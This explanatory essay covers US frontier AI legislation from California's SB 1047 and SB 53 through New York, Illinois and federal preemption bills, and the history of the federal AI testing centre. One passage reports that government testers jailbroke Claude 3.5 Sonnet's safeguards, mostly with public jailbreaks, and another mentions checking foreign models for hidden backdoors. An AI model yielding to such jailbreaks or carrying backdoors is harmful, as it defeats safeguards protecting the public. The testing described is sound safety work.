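In 2024, a bill to regulate frontier AI divided California's Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes, and to let the state sue them if they did not. The Democratic legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

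### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to versions of those models that a company had trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime.

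Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records that let others repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to ask customers whether they meant to train a covered model.

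Courts would have had to make the hardest judgement, which was what counted as "unreasonable". If the attorney general sued, a judge would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with those of companies with similar models. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have asked for damages and a court order.

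SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold. The governor would have appointed five members, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and legislative leaders the other four. The bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone or holding a financial interest in a company they regulated, but it let whoever appointed them dismiss them at any time, so they could have lost their seats for acting independently.

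### Democrats and AI companies on both sides

SB 1047 passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, after amendments, it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In the Assembly, 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill. The other 16 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats did not vote for it. At least one of them voted against it, because there were 16 votes against and only 15 other Republicans.

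A bill in California needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against it. The state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber) therefore counts many abstentions as support for its position when it opposes a bill. Some legislators abstain because they are unwilling to vote against a colleague, according to its annual vote record (CalChamber, 2025). In one committee vote on SB 1047, all eight Democrats voted in favour and all three Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*.

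Outside the legislature, the best-known opponents were also Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed, and eight of California's Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it. They worried that it would drive developers out of the state and discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, since a developer might be liable for what other people did with a copy. Wiener had already partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but he had not removed the liability.

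The AI industry was divided too. OpenAI opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), as did Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Senator Scott Wiener made many of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and was then campaigning for Trump, supported the bill. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Wiener's office. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

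Most Republican legislators did not support the bill, but they were too few to stop it. The outcome depended on which of two groups of allies the Democratic governor sided with.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the argument that a state has no role in regulating national security risks. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI capabilities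 were developing.

Some of this criticism of regulating by size is fair. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous specialised model escapes SB 53 at least as easily as it would have escaped SB 1047. Either Newsom changed his mind about thresholds, or he cared less about the threshold than about what developers above it would have to do.

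On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state write a better bill. The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a pioneer of computer vision; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court; and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 weeks earlier, so not everyone saw the group as neutral at the start. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside assessment of risks. The report took no position on any particular bill.

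### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out. The bill then had only two main parts, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. An early Senate analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53*, listed no opponents. Wiener added disclosure duties after the final report came out, and in July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made further amendments taken from the report, including one that required developers to disclose when a model passed a threshold of dangerous capability.

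The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the law he signed, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Written protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Published framework in which the developer sets its own thresholds |
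| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the developer must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
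| Companies renting out computing | Must identify large customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They must also follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false statements about it.

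SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in their rules on release. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model would help attackers disable hospitals across the state, and the developer releases it anyway. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer has complied if it disclosed the result and its framework permits the release. The objection that developers should not set their own limits on risk therefore applies to SB 53 too, but the law lets other people read the framework and object to it.

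### Did the experts take the matter out of politics?

The experts clearly influenced the law. SB 53's opening findings cite the working group, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. But the same analysis lists more than a dozen ways legislators had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, although the working group had favoured outside assessment. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

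Legislators reached figures such as the $1 million penalty by bargaining after the experts had finished their work. No study of AI capabilities could have shown that $1 million was the right amount.

The experts' report gave politicians terms they could agree on. Newsom could sign a bill based on evidence he had asked for without appearing to reverse his veto, and Wiener could return to the subject with the backing of the governor's own advisers. Disclosure was also easy to agree on because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported SB 53, but at the time of the committee's analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

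The report's influence is hard to judge because the bill also became far less expensive for companies in the same months. Newsom might have signed a law this mild in 2024 without any working group. The ozone treaty is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since it also combined authoritative science with low costs. The working group most plausibly influenced which duties the bill imposed. Disclosure and incident reporting remained after negotiations, but the ban on unreasonably risky releases was not restored.

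### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, both chambers of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by the Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The bill went further than SB 53, but the legislature later scaled it back. The June version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to write a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could reach $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence.

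Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had until the end of the year to decide. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against the bill, and Hochul's office proposed replacing most of it with the language of SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it at its next session, and Hochul signed RAISE on those terms in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The agreed changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, limited the main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's 15 days, and obtained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.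 (Bores later ran for Congress and became a target of industry campaign money.)

Hochul had a respectable argument. A developer that sells one model across the country benefits from having one set of duties, and Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A common standard may also be easier to defend in Washington than fifty different ones. But Hochul's position meant that New York gave up the one provision that would have let a state challenge a release.

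### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, includes an audit requirement that California had dropped. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. It otherwise resembles the California and New York laws.

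An audit reduces the developer's role in judging its own conduct, because someone else checks whether the company kept its promises. But an audit cannot strengthen a weak promise. If a developer's framework permits the release of a model that helps attackers, the developer can release one and an auditor can still confirm that it followed the framework.

### Do state votes divide by party?

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the 59 members of the California Assembly who voted for SB 53. Four were Republicans: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. For New York, we can work out the minimum number of Republicans in favour from the vote totals and each party's seat count, by assuming that every Democrat voted yes.

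| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly | 48–16 | 46 of 62 | 2 of 17 |
| SB 53, California Assembly | 59–7 | 55 of 60 | 4 of 20 |
| RAISE, New York Assembly | 119–22 | At most 103 of 103 | At least 16 of 47 |
| RAISE, New York Senate | 58–1 | At most 41 of 41 | At least 17 of 22 |

In California, party predicted votes well. About 74 per cent of Assembly Democrats voted for SB 1047, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. For SB 53 the figures were 92 and 20 per cent, so the party gap grew from 62 points to 72 even though the bill was milder. Weakening the bill mainly won over more Democrats. It also reduced the votes against from 16 to 7, but most Republicans still did not vote for it.

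Republicans in California's Senate seem to have objected to AI bills once the bills imposed substantial duties on companies, or once lobbyists had explained those duties to them. SB 53 passed by 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, when it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. At least seven of the ten Republican senators must have voted for it. In September, after the disclosure duties were added, the vote was 29 to 8, close to a party-line split. The vote on SB 1047 had shifted similarly, from 32–1 to 30–9.

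The same pattern appears in California bills unrelated to catastrophes. According to CalChamber's record, the Assembly passed SB 7, which restricted automated decisions about employees, by 45 to 17 in 2025, and AB 1018, which covered automated decisions more broadly, by 50 to 16. AB 1064, a bill to protect children from certain chatbots, had wider support, with a final vote of 60 to 8. These votes suggest that Republicans treated AI bills like other business regulation, with more sympathy when children were involved. Newsom vetoed both SB 7 and AB 1064, so on these subjects too the decisive disagreement was among Democrats.

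In New York, by contrast, at least three-quarters of Republican senators voted for RAISE while it still contained the ban on unreasonably risky releases. This is the best evidence from any state that a strict frontier bill can win Republican votes. But it is weaker than it looks, because legislators passed the bill in the rush at the end of the session and could expect the governor to renegotiate it. Republicans could therefore support AI safety with little risk of being responsible for the final text.

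All three states have Democratic governors and Democratic majorities in both chambers, so Republican votes there don't affect the outcome and may not show how Republicans would vote if they did. The table also covers only three bills. Sponsors weaken a bill until it can pass, so a lopsided vote may reflect how much the sponsors conceded. A frontier AI law in a state that Republicans govern would be a better test. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed one with disclosure duties in 2026, and a Republican White House opposed it.

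## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

The White House's opposition to a Republican's bill in Utah was part of a longer campaign to stop states from regulating AI. The campaign reached Congress in May 2025, when House Republicans proposed suspending state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. By December 2026, the leading proposals called for adding federal rules and leaving stronger state laws in place. None of these plans has become law, so states still write most of the binding rules aimed specifically at American AI developers.

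### The ten-year moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that the moratorium would have replaced the suspended laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

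The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, with no Democrats in favour. The bill also covered taxes, health insurance and immigration, so the party-line vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium on state AI laws and would have voted no because of it.

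Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that excludes provisions that are not about money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband funding. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put each state's share of an existing $42 billion programme at risk.

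State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium, as did 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to protect a Tennessee law that stops companies from imitating musicians' voices with AI. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

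Senators were less united than the vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for deletion once the compromise had failed. The letters are better evidence of opposition in both parties, because the people who signed them did not have to take a position. But some opposed the moratorium because they wanted strict rules for technology companies, some because they wanted to protect children or musicians, and some because they objected on principle to Washington overruling the states. They could all oppose it without agreeing on what a federal AI law should contain.

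### The executive order of December 2025

House Republican leaders tried to revive preemption that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

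The task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or violates free speech. The commerce argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from farms in other states. Similarly, a state may be able to impose conditions on AI models that companies train elsewhere. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption effort since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

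The order also asked White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure, on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and on any other topics the advisers might add. These exemptions applied only to the proposal to Congress and did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

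New York and Illinois adopted their frontier laws despite the order. Colorado replaced its algorithmic bias law, which the order had singled out for criticism, with one easier on business. But Colorado had postponed the original law months before Trump signed the order, so the order can't have been the only reason for the change.

### Three years of preemption in exchange for audits

The 2026 bills offered federal regulation in return for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. In June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have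 required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have required them to report serious incidents and let independent organisations assess their precautions.

In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It was unclear how many laws this covered. Trahan's office listed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock thought courts would apply it to more laws than these. The draft defined development to include training a model and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. If a company could comply with a state ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm only by retraining its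 model, the ban would in effect regulate development, even though it looks like a rule about how companies use AI, which the draft left to the states.

Courts have disregarded such wording before. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which a federal preemption clause barred states from doing. California won the 2023 case mainly because Congress had passed no such clause for pig farms. Supporters of preemption therefore need a statute and cannot rely on the executive order.

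Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called its preemption a non-starter. The House Democratic Commission on AI said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, had started running advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the bill would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

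Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but would have rejected it because its preemption was too broad. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on those subjects.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposed something close to that exchange. It kept the parts of the draft that dealt with the most powerful models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that moving from draft to bill took seven weeks, which is quick for Congress.

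The bill imposes more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or at release. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it complies. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending exceeds $10 billion, the developer must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

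Under the bill, precautions count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private assessor would make this comparison, at least until the government stepped in. The two officials who put the harm from a bad release at 99 and at 9 disagreed about the same comparison.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could use other means, such as export controls, to restrict a model on these grounds. But a court could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced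 it, except on constitutional claims. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a suspension of that length could end before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it.

The preemption clause in the text from Representative Trahan's office is narrower than the one in the June draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could sue developers that broke the main federal duties. But the clause has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

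Under this wording, a state could also argue that it was free to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as California's SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would answer that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme. A court might read the word "new" as exempting laws already in force, although the summary makes clear that the sponsors meant to displace the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

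The bill won over some critics of the June draft. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now called it imperfect but the strongest federal frontier AI bill so far, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In early September the bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

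### November's proposals leave stronger state laws in place

The Senate's September draft, which also overrode state AI laws, met similar resistance. On 16 September ARI (2026) and at least 17 other groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could exceed. The signatories included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, which conservatives are more likely to cite.

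On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, two House proposals adopted that approach. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive. Her revision would also create an Office of AI Security under a head whom the Senate must confirm, whereas in the July bill the commerce secretary alone would have chosen the responsible official. (Whether such an office could resist a president is a separate legal question.)

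The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

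| Proposal | State AI laws | Federal rules for developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Suspended for ten years | None | Deleted by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development overridden for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Never advanced as a whole; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
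| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Much the same, plus emergency orders | Introduced but not enacted; Trahan now proposes a revision |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Revised FRONTIER Act with an Office of AI Security | Proposed, without a Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Safety frameworks, outside checks, incident reports, emergency orders | Outline from sponsors in both parties |

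### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up making the rules for everyone. California has about 12 per cent of the American population. A voter in Ohio whose AI tools change because of a Californian law can't vote against the legislators who passed it, but does have a representative in Congress.

Supporters of preemption also say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a national framework would help the United States lead in AI as well as protect Americans. Complying with different state rules is hardest for companies too small to employ lawyers in every state. But the frontier laws are a weak example of this problem, because their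 main duties apply only to very large developers and the three states copied much of each other's text. Differences between state laws cause more trouble on subjects such as chatbots and automated hiring, and the FRONTIER Act would have left most of those laws alone.

A better argument is that states lack the means to regulate frontier developers well. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law sets only vague standards for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors and write detailed rules about conflicts of interest. It could also require better safety frameworks. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing only a bare, general description of its precautions.

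This is a strong case for a federal law, but it doesn't show that the federal law should displace state laws. Federal auditors could do their work while California kept its own reporting rules. Supporters of preemption need to show that complying with both would cost more than the additional state protection is worth. If a developer has to file two nearly identical reports about the same model, the second probably costs little and adds little protection. It would be harder to defend a state law that required a kind of test no other state required.

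### The case for letting states continue

States can try out rules before Congress applies them nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls states "laboratories of democracy" for AI laws. The June draft supports that description, since some of its transparency rules come almost word for word from California's SB 53. The 2025 moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing that law, leaving Congress with less to draw on.

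States also act faster than Congress. Three have passed frontier laws, while Congress has passed none. Bullock's main worry about the June draft was that it would block the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and stricter rules may be easier to pass. If Congress overrides the states and then can't agree on an update, the country could be stuck with rules written in 2026.

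The July bill made this problem worse by removing the expiry date. It would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the federal law, and states would still be unable to demand audits of them.

Letting states continue to set their own rules also has a drawback, because the effects of one state's choices about frontier AI reach other states. An attacker in Nevada can use a model to shut down a hospital in Maine. Residents of a state with no AI law depend on what California or New York decides. A federal minimum would protect them without stopping other states from going further, which is the main attraction of the November proposals.

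### Why Congress has not settled the question

The moratorium failed in 2025 because Republicans disagreed with each other. They controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and were using a procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democratic opposition alone could not have stopped it.

The dispute was partly about federalism, but Congress doesn't always defer to the states. In 2003 the Senate voted 97–0 for a bill against junk email that overrode most state laws on the subject, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect. That bill replaced the state laws with a federal rule. The moratorium on state AI laws included no federal replacement, so a governor who favoured light regulation could easily oppose it alongside one who wanted strict regulation.

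Industry pressure helps explain why preemption keeps coming back, but it is a weaker explanation for why Congress can't decide. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills. In June 2026, it published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But companies wanted different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, and industry groups were among the opponents of the June draft. Companies that hoped for preemption with few duties had little reason to accept a bill that imposed many.

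Once preemption had to go through an ordinary bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. If ten Republicans refused to override state laws, the bill would need 17 Democrats. If those Democrats demanded strict federal standards and five more Republicans left as a result, it would need 22. Concessions that won votes from one party could lose as many from the other, and Trump's opposition to regulation made Republican votes harder to get.

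Democrats could also accept delay. If Congress did nothing, the state laws stayed in force, and many Democrats preferred those laws to a weak federal replacement. Republicans who disliked all AI regulation could accept having no federal law too. Supporters of a strong national standard lost the most from the deadlock.

The November proposals begin to test whether preemption was the main obstacle. If it was, dropping preemption should attract Republicans who care about states' rights. Maloy is one example. But three Republicans had sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws, and by 4 December none had sponsored Trahan's revision. A few weeks is too short a test, especially at the end of a Congress. Still, the lack of Republican sponsors suggests that some Republicans will support federal rules only in return for preemption, and that many who opposed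 the moratorium did not want federal regulation either. Party differences therefore probably explain more of the deadlock in 2026 than in 2025.

Senators also disagree about a proposed new committee on AI. The choice of committee matters because its chair can decide whether a bill gets a hearing. Until now, the Commerce Committee has had jurisdiction over much of AI policy. Its chair, Cruz, led the Senate effort for the moratorium.

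Democrats will choose the committee chairs in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard has become possible. To pass one, a Democratic majority would still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, and Republicans could ask for preemption in return.

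## The US government's AI testing centre and its independence

Measuring what models can do comes closer than any other task in AI safety policy to meeting Paul Tucker's conditions for delegation. In 2023 the United States gave that task to a small body in the Department of Commerce. The body has since had three names, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026. Congress has not written the body into law, so each administration has been free to decide what it is for.

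### A testing body inside a standards agency

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023, placing it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards, and had published a framework for managing AI risks that January. It already employed people who knew how to design tests. It also regulates almost nobody, and companies may be more willing to show unfinished products to an agency that can't fine them. NIST was also a practical choice because the commerce secretary could open an institute there without an act of Congress, which a new regulator would have needed.

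In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. That autumn, American and British testers examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it tasks in biology, hacking and software development and compared its results with those of other models. They also tried to get round its safeguards. Most of the American attempts succeeded, using jailbreaks that were already public.

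The institute could only report such a result. It had no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or make a developer fix a fault.

### From safety to "standards and innovation"

The second Trump administration distrusted the word "safety". In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a Department of Commerce statement, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

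The institute's guidelines were voluntary, so they had not limited anyone directly. But a legislature can give voluntary guidelines legal force by referring to them in a law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance, so Lutnick's complaint had some basis.

The new mandate kept much of the old testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty can conflict with testing, because a finding that an American model helps attackers would be evidence for the foreign regulation the centre is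 supposed to oppose.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. Supporting the "secure deployment" of American AI was the focus area closest to the institute's original purpose.

### Two directors and a halt to reports

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, and sources told the Washington Post that he was removed for this reason (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The next director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

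The centre continued to gain access to models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives.

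In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hsiao (2026) relayed on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The centre's own tests are unclassified, so it could hardly run the classified testing that Executive Order 14409 had set up eight days earlier. The centre was also not prominent in the export-control order against Anthropic, and the White House did not include it among the agencies named in July for Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities.

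The centre published several documents after the halt, according to NIST's list of publications, so later accounts that it "stopped publishing its research" are overstated. These documents include draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, and assessments of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers a model whose weights anyone can download. The centre found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. NIST (2026) compares models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have a 91 per cent chance if it rated 400 points higher.

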